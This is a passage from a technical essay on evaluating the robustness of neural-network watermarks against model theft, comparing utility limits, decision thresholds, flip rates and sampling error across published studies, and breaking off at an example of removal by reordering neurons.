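| 10% of accuracy | Loses 9.4 points, errors rise to 15.2% (2.6 times) | Loses 7.5 points, errors rise to 32.1% (1.3 times) |
| Errors at most double | Loses 5.8 points, errors rise to 11.6% | Loses 24.5 points, errors rise to 49.0% |

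A relative limit of 10% is looser than a limit of five points for any model that is more than 50% accurate. It also allows accurate models to lose more points than inaccurate ones. A limit on how much errors can multiply allows accurate models to lose fewer points, because they have fewer errors to begin with. Letting errors double would allow the ImageNet model to fall to about 51% accuracy, a larger loss than the same rule allows the other model.

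The ranking of the published removals depends on which of the three units is used. The last three rows come from Szyller and colleagues' test with a second copy, and compare that copy with the owner's model.

| Removal | Accuracy before and after | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken and colleagues, MNIST, triggers with added text | 99.90% → 98.34% | 1.6 | 98.4% | 16.6 |
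| Aiken and colleagues, CIFAR-10, Adi and colleagues' mark trained from the start | 91.85% → 84.73% | 7.1 | 92.2% | 1.9 |
| Szyller and colleagues, large traffic-sign model | 98.42% → 97.30% | 1.1 | 98.9% | 1.7 |
| Szyller and colleagues, large CIFAR-10 model | 94.66% → 84.85% | 9.8 | 89.6% | 2.8 |
| Szyller and colleagues, Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) | 74.62% → 70.95% | 3.7 | 95.1% | 1.1 |

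The MNIST removal causes one of the smallest losses in percentage points of accuracy but by far the largest proportional increase in errors. The original misread 10 digits in 10,000, and the surrogate misreads 166. Whether that matters depends on the use. Someone using the model to read postcodes might have to correct more than sixteen times as many letters by hand, whereas a hobbyist would probably not notice.

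The losses in the CIFAR-10 rows are close to the numerical limits. Aiken and colleagues' removal loses more than five points of accuracy but less than 10% of the model's accuracy. Szyller and colleagues' removal exceeds both limits, the second by less than half a point. Szyller and colleagues, who designed the watermark, still accept this as a removal that preserves utility, so they allow the thief a larger loss than either limit would.

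Another drawback of relative limits is that they measure from zero accuracy, although guessing is right half the time with two classes. If a two-class model is 95% accurate and a thief's version keeps 90% of that, the thief's version is 85.5% accurate. The advantage over guessing falls from 45 points to 35.5, a loss of about 21%. Under the same rule, the 94.20% model for the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset would lose about 11% of its advantage.

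Papers do not always make the unit clear. Shafieinejad and colleagues' "3.7%" could mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy, though the two are nearly equal for a loss this small. Szyller and colleagues also express the extra loss from removal as a percentage of the loss from the original copying. Removing the watermark from their large CIFAR-10 model lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, which was 57% of the copying loss. For a small model, the drop was 7.9 points but only 20% of the copying loss, because copying had already lowered its accuracy so much.

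### Which model the loss is measured from

The three studies in the table that give a single figure for acceptable loss all measure that loss from the watermarked model. This is the model the thief took, but any utility lost in embedding the watermark lowers the baseline, so the thief can end up with a less useful model and still stay within the limit.

ChainMarks lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points on both datasets, so using a marked or an unmarked model as the baseline would rarely change whether a removal attack counted as successful there. Yang and colleagues compared ten marking methods and found much larger differences on CIFAR-100. One method, Margin-based, relabels ordinary pictures at random and trains the model to be very sure of the new labels. The marked model's accuracy was 41.20%, compared with 51.59% for an unmarked one.

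With a limit of five points from the marked model, a surrogate of the Margin-based model could score as low as 36.20%, more than 15 points below an unmarked network. If the same limit were measured from the unmarked model, the surrogate would need at least 46.59%. The owner's marked model scores below that, so a thief would have to improve the stolen model by over five points to succeed. The scheme would then look robust because watermarking had already damaged the model.

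A marked model can also score higher than its unmarked counterpart. With a scheme called EWE, which ties the trigger pictures closely to ordinary ones during training, the marked model scored 59.09% in the same comparison and the unmarked one scored 51.67%. Training with the mark seems to have done more than embed it. A surrogate that scored seven points below the marked model would fail a five-point limit measured from that model, but would still be slightly better than the unmarked one.

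An unmarked baseline removes the effect of the owner's choices, but it is harder to establish because researchers have to train a second model. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the unmarked CIFAR-10 models scored between 82.34% and 85.31%, depending on the watermarking scheme they were paired with. That range of about three points is most of a five-point limit on accuracy loss.

DAWN complicates the choice of which model to measure the loss from, because the mark exists only in the thief's copy. The second copy of the large CIFAR-10 model scored 9.8 points below the owner's model, but the first copy, which still carried the mark, was already 6.3 points below. Removing the mark therefore lowered the score by 3.6 points, which would meet a five-point limit measured from the marked copy but not one measured from the owner's model.

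The same distinction weakens Szyller and colleagues' claim that DAWN defeats thieves who have little data. Before any attempt at removal, the thief's first copy of their small traffic-sign model scored 50.66%, 41 points below the owner's 91.5%. Removing the watermark lowered the score by another 21 points. Measuring the full 62-point loss from the owner's model therefore overstates the effect of removal, because two thirds of that loss came from the difficulty of copying a model with so few pictures.

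A third possible baseline is the model that the thief could train from scratch on the same data. Earlier tests on MNIST gave the thief the whole test set for removing the watermark. Aiken and colleagues point out that even half of those images are enough to train a new model to over 90% accuracy, so a thief with that much data would have no reason to steal one.

They respond by restricting the thief's data. Lu and colleagues do the same, arguing that copying a model by extraction needs more than 30% of the training data, which a thief would rarely have for a commercial model trained on private data. A small data allowance makes it plausible that the thief could not train a comparable model, but it doesn't measure how far short of the stolen model the thief's own would fall. Aiken and colleagues list the accuracy of the marked model and the surrogate, but not the accuracy of a network trained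 only on the thief's pictures.

The missing figure, the accuracy a thief could reach by training only on their own pictures, could change how we judge a loss. The CIFAR-10 surrogate was 84.73% accurate, 7.1 points below the marked model. If the thief could have reached a hypothetical 60% alone, the theft would still have gained them almost 25 points. If they could have reached 88%, they would have done better without the stolen model. The loss is 7.1 points in both cases because it is measured only against the marked model.

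Shafieinejad and colleagues' experiments come close to the second case. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they gave half the training pictures to the owner and half to the thief, so a thief with correct labels could presumably have trained a model about as accurate as the owner's. For CIFAR-100, splitting the data would have lowered accuracy by about 10%, so they let the two sets overlap. Compared with training from scratch on correct labels, stealing the model saved the thief only the work of labelling.

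## How the verdict on robustness changes with the limit

At a utility limit of five percentage points, none of the eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues tested was robust on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. At least one attack removed each scheme's watermark, even with the settings that suited the owner best. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme lowered the stolen model's accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, removal lowered accuracy by about three points for EWE, Jia and colleagues' scheme that ties trigger pictures to ordinary ones, and by at most two for each of the other ten schemes. These losses determine most of the verdicts that the same experiments would have produced under other limits.

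### Scoring the eleven schemes again

Let L* be the smallest stealing loss at which any tested attack brings a scheme's watermark accuracy below the decision threshold. The scheme is robust at a utility limit L only if L* > L. A looser limit can therefore change a scheme's verdict from robust to broken, but only a stricter one can change it from broken to robust. All eleven schemes would thus also fail at a limit of ten points, or under the 90% rule of Choi and colleagues.

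| Utility limit | Robust on CIFAR-10 | Robust on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | None | None |
| 5 points | None | None |
| 2 points | None | EWE |
| 1 point | None | EWE, and any other scheme whose removal cost more than one point |

The reported loss for EWE is three points, so if the limit were also three points, the verdict on EWE would depend on whether the exact loss was 2.9 or 3.1. If the limit were one point, the number of robust schemes on ImageNet would depend on the individual losses for the other ten schemes, and the text of the study gives only an upper bound for those.

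The table could slightly understate robustness at strict limits. Lukas and colleagues assume that the owner picks the setting that leaves the thief with the least accurate surrogate, which is not always the setting where the thief loses the most accuracy relative to the source model. For example, one setting might give a source model with 94.0% accuracy and a surrogate with 93.3%, while another gives 94.6% and 93.4%. Under the five-point rule, the owner prefers the first setting, where the thief loses 0.7 points. Under a one-point rule, the second setting would defeat the attack because the thief loses 1.2 points. Embedding a mark usually lowers the source model's accuracy by only about one point, so such differences are probably small.

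Measuring the thief's loss by the percentage increase in errors, instead of in points of accuracy, changes the comparison between the two datasets. Losing one point on CIFAR-10 raises the number of errors in 10,000 pictures from 580 to 680, or 17%. Removing EWE on ImageNet lowers accuracy by three points, which raises errors from 2,452 to 2,752, or 12%. If the limit allowed errors to grow by at most 15%, the thief could lose up to 0.87 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points on ImageNet. EWE would then fail on ImageNet, while a CIFAR-10 scheme would count as robust if removing it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

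EWE's success at two points also depends on how good a single attack is. On ImageNet, transfer learning removed its mark within the five-point limit, but no modification of the weights did, nor did training a new network from scratch on the source model's answers. For the transfer learning attack, Lukas and colleagues started from a public network that Google had trained on Open Images, a large collection of varied photographs, and continued training it on the source model's answers. Copying an ImageNet classifier this way may usually lose three points, in which case EWE would protect its owner by ruling out easier attacks, without making the copy worse. A thief with a better starting network might lose less than two points, and EWE would then fail at that limit too.

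The same caution applies to every L* in the literature, since each is only an upper bound on the utility loss that removal requires, and a new attack can lower it but not raise it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues that researchers have tested trigger-set watermarks against too few attacks and neglected attacks adapted to a particular scheme.

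### A stricter limit means the thief needs more data

A copy trained on more pictures is usually more accurate, so the utility limit determines how many pictures the thief needs. To stay within the five-point limit on CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues needed 20,000 pictures to train a copy from scratch and 5,000 with transfer learning. On ImageNet, meeting the same limit took at least 500,000 pictures with either method, or 39% of the training set.

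A two-point limit on accuracy loss would raise the required accuracy from 89.20% to 92.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.48% to 73.48% on ImageNet, and the thief would need more pictures to reach it. A CIFAR-10 copy trained on only 5,000 pictures barely meets the five-point limit, so it is not the same copy as the one that loses less than one point. A one-point limit would leave all eleven schemes broken on CIFAR-10, but it would make removal by copying considerably harder for a thief with few pictures.

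On ImageNet, the verdict on EWE could depend on how much data the thief is allowed. Lukas and colleagues let thieves who copy the model use all the training pictures, but limited those who modify its weights to a third, or about 427,000. A copy needed 500,000 pictures to reach 70.48%, so no copy would have reached it with only a third. EWE had already resisted every modification of the weights, so it would presumably have counted as robust at the five-point limit. A somewhat looser limit could have made it fail again.

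The 500,000 figure depends on which network the thief starts from. Lukas and colleagues cite work in which networks trained on up to 300 million other pictures learned ImageNet from as few as ten examples per class, or 10,000 pictures in all. A thief with access to such a network might meet a strict limit with far less data.

### An attack can fail for two reasons

In their results table, Lukas and colleagues use the same symbol for "robust" whether the mark survived an attack or the surrogate lost too much accuracy.

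Knockoff Nets, another copying method, failed in both ways. The thief trains a new network on the source model's outputs for images from a different dataset, in this case Open Images. Lukas and colleagues tried it against ten of the schemes, and the table lists seven as robust on CIFAR-10 and all ten as robust on ImageNet. They explain that the CIFAR-10 copies kept almost all of the marks, while on ImageNet they could not train an accurate copy.

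Uchida and colleagues' scheme writes its message into the model's weights, so a copy trained from scratch should not contain it. Knockoff Nets, which trains such a copy, removed the message on CIFAR-10 and almost certainly did so on ImageNet too. The scheme still counts as robust on ImageNet because the copy was too inaccurate, even though a thief content with a poor classifier would have got one without the mark.

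By contrast, when Knockoff Nets failed against Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10, the copy still gave enough of the secret trigger labels to support an ownership claim. Loosening the utility limit would not change that verdict. It could do so only for copies that lost the watermark but also lost more accuracy than the limit allows. Labelling those cases separately would show readers which results depend on the limit.

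The distinction may also explain part of the difference between the two datasets. In 18 of the 99 pairings of scheme and attack in the table, the attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 and failed on ImageNet. The opposite happened in only five. Lukas and colleagues suggest that marks are harder to remove from ImageNet models because the models and the task are more complex, and because attacks there reduce accuracy more. The second reason concerns the utility condition, so in some of the 18 failures the surrogate may have lost the mark but fallen below the accuracy floor. This almost certainly happened with Knockoff Nets and the three schemes that write their marks into the network's weights or internal values.

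A watermark may also be labelled "not robust" either because the owner reads the message and finds too few matching bits or because the owner cannot read it at all. Uchida and colleagues' key fits a layer of a particular shape, so the owner cannot apply it to a surrogate with a different architecture. Lukas and colleagues count this as a removal, and a different utility limit would change that verdict only if it excluded the surrogate.

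Some individual entries are uncertain simply because the study's text and table disagree. According to the text, Blackmarks is robust when a thief trains a new network of the same design on the source model's answers, but the table lists it as broken on both datasets. The text also states that transfer learning removed every mark on CIFAR-10, but the table shows that DAWN survived. The overall result does not depend on these entries, because other attacks removed both marks. Lukas and colleagues also report that transfer learning combined with label smoothing, which trains the copy to be less certain of its answers, removed all eleven marks on both datasets.

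### The decision threshold moves the verdict too

The smallest accuracy loss at which removal succeeds depends on how weak the watermark must become to count as removed. Suppose a thief can run an attack at four strengths against a CIFAR-10 classifier that has 94.20% accuracy and carries a 100-bit watermark message. The figures below are invented.

| Strength of attack | Accuracy of surrogate | Stealing loss | Matching bits |
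|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 93.9% | 0.3 points | 88 |
| Moderate | 93.2% | 1.0 points | 71 |
| Strong | 90.7% | 3.5 points | 57 |
| Extreme | 87.2% | 7.0 points | 51 |

An owner who accepts a 5% rate of false claims needs about 59 matching bits, so the thief has to use the strong attack and lose 3.5 points. An owner who accepts only one false claim in a million needs about 74 bits, so the moderate attack is enough and the thief loses only one point. Combining these two thresholds with two utility limits gives four verdicts on the same scheme.

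| | 5% false claims | One false claim in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5 points | Not robust | Not robust |
| Limit of 2 points | Robust | Not robust |

The scheme counts as robust only under a strict limit on the thief's loss of accuracy and a lenient limit on false accusations. If both limits were strict, it would count as broken. In his thesis, Lukas makes the permitted loss of accuracy and the rate of false claims explicit parameters of the security game, so a robustness claim in that form has to specify both.

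A misprinted threshold can change the verdict just as a deliberate change can. Lukas and colleagues give an ImageNet threshold of 0.0066 for Adi and colleagues' scheme and 0.0061 for DAWN. Lukas's thesis rounds these to whole percentages but prints 7% and 6%, about ten times too high, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. A surrogate that reproduced three of 100 trigger labels would count as marked under the original thresholds but as clean under the reprinted ones.

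Choi and colleagues compute a separate threshold for each suspect model. Their trigger labels come from a fixed digital signature, so the number of chance matches depends on how the suspect model classifies noise. If an unrelated model classifies most noise images as frogs, it will match most of the triggers that the signature labels "frog". Choi and colleagues therefore estimate how often the suspect model assigns each label to random inputs, and use those frequencies to calculate how many trigger labels it would match by chance. An attack can change these frequencies as well as the number of matches, so two surrogates with equal watermark accuracy may receive different verdicts.

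Research on image watermarks often applies a stricter standard than the 5% used in the classifier study. *WAVES*, a benchmark for marks hidden in images rather than in models, measures detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, detecting a random 100-bit message would require about 66 matching bits. The thief in the invented example would still need the strong attack, since the moderate one leaves 71 bits intact.

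### Reporting the trade-off instead of a single verdict

Studies could let readers choose the limit by publishing how much of the watermark remains at each level of lost utility. Let W(L) be the lowest watermark accuracy that any tested attack reaches with a stealing loss of at most L. In the invented example, W is 0.88 at a loss of 0.3 points, 0.71 at one point and 0.57 at 3.5 points. Removal succeeds at limit L if W(L) is below the decision threshold θ, which readers can also choose.

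The curve also distinguishes schemes that would get the same verdict at a single limit. One mark might survive until the thief has lost four points and then vanish, while another fades steadily from the start. Both would count as broken at five points, but an owner who could tolerate more false claims would gain more from the second. *WAVES* takes a similar approach to images, reporting both how much an attack degrades quality and how well the owner can still detect the mark. It lists testing the two together over a range of attack strengths as one feature of a thorough evaluation.

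If a single number is needed, L*, the smallest loss at which the curve falls below θ, is more informative than a yes or no. It also corresponds closely to how researchers describe robustness in words. In a seminar announcement, *How Robust is Watermarking for Deep Image Classifiers?*, Lukas (2023) describes robustness as the inability to remove a mark without "substantially degrading the model's accuracy". Setting a fixed limit means deciding in advance what "substantially" means, whereas readers who are given L* can judge the degradation for themselves. L* can be negative if the attack removes the mark and improves the model.

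Alongside their verdicts, Lukas and colleagues plot each scheme as a point, with the stealing loss of the best attack on one axis and the remaining watermark accuracy on the other. They mark the Pareto frontier, the set of schemes that no other scheme beats on both measures. On CIFAR-10, the frontier consists of EWE, Deepmarks and Content (which uses a fixed pattern, such as a white square on the picture, as its trigger). On ImageNet, it consists of EWE alone, so the best attack on EWE reduced the stolen model's accuracy the most and left the highest watermark accuracy.

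The frontier ranks schemes only against one another, so some would be on it even if all were worthless. All the schemes on it had fallen below the decision threshold, and their owners could not have claimed the surrogates. On CIFAR-10, every loss was under one point, and the sampling error of a test score near 94% is about a quarter of a point. The differences that put some schemes on the frontier there may have been due to chance.

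Erasing more of the watermark than necessary does not raise the thief's payoff, so the best attack in such a plot will tend to be the mildest one that brings the remaining watermark accuracy below the threshold. A thief who worried that the owner might later adopt a lower threshold could give up some model accuracy to erase more. Plotting a curve for each scheme instead of a single point would show how much model accuracy that would take.

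### The case for a fixed limit

A common limit makes schemes comparable. If one team accepts a loss of ten points and another accepts two, they may reach opposite verdicts because of their limits rather than any difference between the marks. Lukas and colleagues also choose settings using a game that requires a single payoff for each combination of attack and mark, and that payoff depends on a rule for success.

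Setting the limit before the experiments also prevents researchers from choosing one that suits their conclusion. After seeing the ImageNet results, a defender of EWE could argue for a limit of two points and call the scheme robust, while a critic could argue for four and call it broken. L* is less open to this kind of selection, but readers deciding whether to use a scheme still need a limit to compare L* with.

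Cost is a weaker argument against curves, at least for classifiers of this size. Transfer learning on ImageNet took Lukas and colleagues 23 hours on one graphics processor, which they could rent for $0.43 an hour. Running ten strengths of the attack against all eleven schemes would take 2,530 hours and cost about $1,100. In many studies, researchers already try several strengths of each attack and measure the accuracy of every surrogate, so they could publish L* next to a verdict at a fixed limit without new experiments.

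The attack strengths tested would have to be close together for L* to be informative. If a study tests only a mild attack that leaves the watermark intact and a harsh one that removes it with a loss of four points, it will report a smallest loss of four points, even if an attack of intermediate strength would have removed the watermark with a loss of two.

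## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

A fixed utility limit and a curve of losses both measure the thief's loss as a drop in average test accuracy. But two models with the same average can get different inputs right, and the average is only an estimate from a limited number of test inputs. A surrogate can therefore meet a limit and still be worse than its score suggests, or miss it by chance.

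### Damage to a few classes

Lukas and colleagues noticed that embedding a watermark with some schemes, such as Content and EWE, can make the source model unlearn a whole class. Both schemes add a pattern to pictures of one class and train the model to give them a different label, so the model may learn to mislabel that class even when the pattern is missing. On ImageNet this lowers test accuracy by only about 0.1%, because each class makes up a thousandth of the test pictures. Lukas and colleagues therefore recommend checking the loss of accuracy class by class.

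A thief could do the same kind of damage while removing a mark. Under the five-point limit, an ImageNet surrogate could fail completely on 66 classes of average accuracy and still count as well-trained. On CIFAR-10, losing one of the ten classes would lower overall accuracy by about 9.4 points, which exceeds the limit. But accuracy on one class could fall from 94% to 44% within the limit if the other nine stayed the same. A buyer who wants to find ambulances in traffic footage has no use for a model that has lost that class, however well it recognises the others.

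Research on compression, which makes models smaller or faster, suggests that uneven damage is common. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet networks at each of several levels of pruning, a compression method that thieves also use against watermarks. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed by a significantly different amount than overall accuracy did, and the pictures for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks.

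| Weights removed | Test accuracy | Points lost | Classes significantly affected | Pictures with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 0.22 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 0.81 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 1.66 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 4.08 | 637 | 5,136 |

Even the most heavily pruned networks would meet a five-point limit, although pruning affected 637 of the 1,000 classes unevenly. Some classes did better than average, but the typical fall was much larger than the typical rise. The 68 classes flagged at 30% pruning are weaker evidence, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance.

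The changed answers fell mostly on difficult pictures. Unpruned networks labelled only 39.81% of a sample of these pictures correctly, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set. In a collection of celebrity portraits, pruning had more effect on pictures with rare attributes. But not every changed answer is a real loss. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to look at a sample of the ImageNet pictures. Of the pictures with changed answers, 59% showed several objects and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 40% and 9% of the other pictures. A network that answers "paddle" instead of "canoe" for a picture of both may be no less useful.

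### Answers that change while the score stays the same

Accuracy loss is a net figure. Let *a* be the share of test questions that the source model gets right and the surrogate gets wrong, and *b* the share for which the opposite is true. Then

Stealing loss = a − b

Flip rate = a + b

If a surrogate gets 70 of 1,000 questions newly wrong and 60 newly right, its accuracy falls by one point, but 13% of its answers have switched between right and wrong.

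*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in language models compressed by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Across six quantization methods and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

Dutta and colleagues explain that the gains and losses nearly cancel because a model's top two options are closer in probability when its answer is wrong, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. This offsets the lower chance of a change being a gain. On a test with four options, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, but a wrong answer that changes has only about a one in three chance of becoming right. When they tested the largest Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the gap in probability between the top two options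 averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Suppose such a model starts with 60% accuracy. Its answers go from right to wrong on 3.0% of all questions, and it changes a wrong answer on another 5.3%. If a third of those changes are to the right option, 1.8% of all questions go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points, while 4.8% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that usually more than a third of changed wrong answers become right, which makes the net loss smaller.

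Dutta and colleagues tested whether users would notice the difference by giving the models 80 two-part writing and reasoning tasks and having GPT-4 grade the answers out of ten. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 after it, depending on the method. Some of the smaller models scored slightly higher after compression, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading. They describe flips as a warning rather than proof of damage, and say accuracy may be enough if the user's task closely resembles the benchmark.

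A more recent study gives a strong reason not to replace the accuracy limit with a limit on flips. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, counting how often the most likely next word fragment changed. In one of Google's Gemma 3 models, two pruning methods changed nearly the same share of these choices, but one lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. The flip rate measures how far a surrogate has moved from the source model, but not whether it has become worse or how small changes add up over a long task.

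### A good model or a faithful copy

Whether a thief should mind that the surrogate has moved away from the source model depends on what the thief wants it for. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two aims, accuracy and fidelity. Fidelity is the probability that the surrogate M_S gives the same answer as the source model M̂ to an input x, whether or not that answer is right:

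Fidelity = Pr[M_S(x) = M̂(x)]

A thief who wants to use or sell the model needs an accurate copy, and benefits if it corrects some of the original's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this thief with someone who copies a model to study it and prepare attacks on the original. That person needs the copy to make the same mistakes, because an input that fools the copy is then more likely to fool the original.

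Accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity, which is how often a surrogate gives the same answer as the source model. A CIFAR-10 source model with 94.20% accuracy and a surrogate with 89.20% could agree on anywhere from 83.4% to 95.0% of the test pictures, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy of a CIFAR-10 model using 4,000 of its answers and many unlabelled pictures. The copy scored 93.29%, compared with 95.75% for the original, so it would meet a five-point limit on accuracy loss, but it would fail a five-point limit on fidelity loss because it disagreed with the original on 6.0% of the test pictures.

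Extraction may be limited in how closely it can copy a model. Jagielski and colleagues trained ten copies of a clothing classifier on the same set of its answers, varying only the random choices made in training. The copies agreed with each other on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, where the classifier's accuracy was about 90%. They agreed on 67% of pictures altered to mislead a network and on 60% of random noise images. Fixing the random choices raised agreement on ordinary pictures only to 93.7%, because graphics processors do not perform every calculation the same way each time. A thief who modifies stolen weights has an advantage, since the stolen model agrees with the source completely until the first change.

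A thief cannot remove a trigger-set watermark and keep perfect fidelity. A copy that matches the source model on every possible input also matches it on the secret triggers, so the owner can still claim it. To remove the watermark, the thief has to let the copy differ from the source on some inputs, preferably only ones that no customer will send. A message in the weights doesn't create this conflict, because it may disappear without any change in the model's answers.

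Felicio lists some uses that need exact agreement, such as reusing stored answers and checking that a new version of a model behaves like the old one. A thief might have a similar need when replacing a stolen model in a product that customers already rely on. Most thieves in the watermarking literature want a good model, so accuracy is more relevant to them than fidelity. Even high fidelity may not guarantee that two models treat people alike. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier evidence that equally accurate models can differ in fairness, and examines whether stolen copies that closely match their source have the same problem.

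### Confidence and unfamiliar data

A thief who cares only about quality may still need more than test accuracy, such as good calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated classifier is right about nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose a customer has a person check every picture on which the model is less than 90% confident. If a surrogate gives the same answers as the source model but reports 85% confidence for nearly all of them, that person would have to check almost every picture.

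Accuracy does not show whether a network's confidence is well calibrated. Dividing the network's raw scores by a positive constant changes the probabilities it reports but not its top answer. The label smoothing in Lukas and colleagues' combined attack could therefore harm calibration without adding to the stealing loss. This harm may be easy to repair, though, because a thief with a modest number of labelled images can choose the constant that brings confidence back into line with accuracy.

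Poor performance on shifted data, meaning inputs that differ from those used in training and testing, is harder to repair. Hooker and colleagues tested their pruned networks on ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur, fog and other defects. Pruning 90% of the weights reduced accuracy by 5.3% of its original value on clean pictures, 7.73% on pictures with altered brightness, and 40.11% on pictures with shot noise, the grain typical of photographs taken in poor light. Someone who ran such a surrogate on night-time camera footage would lose far more accuracy than the clean test score suggests.

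### The sampling error of a test score

Even for the property it does measure, a test score is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that someone could have asked. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of such samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy.

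| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 94.20% | 0.23 points | ±0.5 points |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 75.48% | 0.19 points | ±0.4 points |
| One ImageNet class | 50 | 75% | 6.1 points | ±12 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 50% | 3.6 points | ±7 points |

GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions for language models. Each question is worth half a point, so whether a surrogate meets a one-point limit depends on whether it answers one or two fewer questions correctly.

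The third row shows a limit of class-by-class checks. Fifty pictures of a class are enough to show that a model has lost the class entirely, but not that accuracy on it has fallen by ten points. Hooker and colleagues could detect smaller changes because they averaged over 30 networks at each level of pruning.

### Why both models should answer the same questions

Stealing loss is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. If a study tests the two models on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For CIFAR-10 models with 94.20% and 93.20% accuracy, this standard error is 0.34 points.

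Using the same pictures for both models reduces the error. A sample with unusually many hard pictures lowers both scores, and most of this effect disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Only the questions on which exactly one model is right contribute to the difference. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Miller's formula for paired comparisons becomes

SE = √((f − s²)/n)

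where *f* is the flip rate and *s* the stealing loss, both as fractions. If 2% of the answers flip and the loss is one point, the standard error on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.34 to 0.14 points. On GPQA-Diamond, with a flip rate of 10% and the same loss, it falls from 5.0 to 2.2 points. Studies that publish flip rates would therefore also give readers what they need to calculate the error of the loss.

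Language models add another source of error because they usually pick each word partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a description of software for comparing test results, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a model solves half of the 164 problems in a programming test, and its score has a standard error of 4 points. Comparing two models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduces the error of the comparison to between 1 and 2 points.

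When questions are related, the simple formula for standard error understates the uncertainty in an accuracy figure. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong, so the true standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points the formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, a study needs four times as many questions to reach the precision it claims.

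### When a one-point limit cannot be verified

To show that a surrogate meets a utility limit, a study has to rule out a true loss above the limit, so an observed loss below it is not enough. If the study accepts a 5% risk of error, the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors must be below the limit. To show that the surrogate exceeds the limit, the study needs an observed loss that is still above it after subtracting 1.645 standard errors. If neither condition holds, the result is inconclusive.

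On CIFAR-10, with a flip rate of 4%, the paired standard error is about 0.2 points. A study could confirm that a surrogate with an observed loss of 0.5 points meets a one-point limit, and that one with a loss of 1.5 points does not. Observed losses between roughly 0.7 and 1.3 points would be too close to the limit to tell. This uncertainty applies to accuracy on new pictures, so a study that measures accuracy only on the 10,000 in the test set can apply its limit exactly.

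Even a surrogate with the same score as the source model could not pass on GPQA-Diamond. With a flip rate of 10%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the study could not rule out a loss of 3.7 points. Complete agreement would not be enough either, because a surrogate that truly loses one question in a hundred and gains none would have about a 14% chance of losing none of the benchmark's 198 questions.

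If a model scores the same before and after watermark removal, confirming that its true accuracy loss is below one point takes about 2,700 questions when 10% of answers change between right and wrong, and about 540 when 2% do. If the observed loss is half a point, those numbers roughly quadruple. Combining several benchmarks, as fingerprint studies do, supplies more questions, but the combined score can hide a large loss on one benchmark.

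Miller's example is less favourable because it assumes two models that agree less closely than a surrogate and its source might. With 198 questions and one answer to each, a difference must be at least 13.2 points for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten answers per question, that minimum falls to 7.5 points. Ignoring the randomness of individual answers, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a one-point difference would take about 8,700.

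## Removal that costs nothing and marks built to make removal costly

Some removals leave the model's answer to every input unchanged. The stealing loss is then zero on any test, which meets even a utility limit of zero, so success depends only on whether the owner can still find the mark. Some designers try to prevent such removals by tying the mark to the model's abilities, so that a thief cannot remove it without losing more utility than the limit allows.

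### Reordering the neurons

A network's weights connect small units called neurons. In the most common design, a neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The next layer then multiplies this value by the neuron's outgoing weight. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output might compute

y = 5 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + 1 · max(0, 3x₁ + x₂)

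If a thief swaps the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only the order of the two terms in the sum changes, so the output stays the same for every input. But suppose the owner uses the key to read a four-bit message from the signs of the incoming weights, in the order the file stores them.

| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for x₁ = x₂ = 1 | Message |
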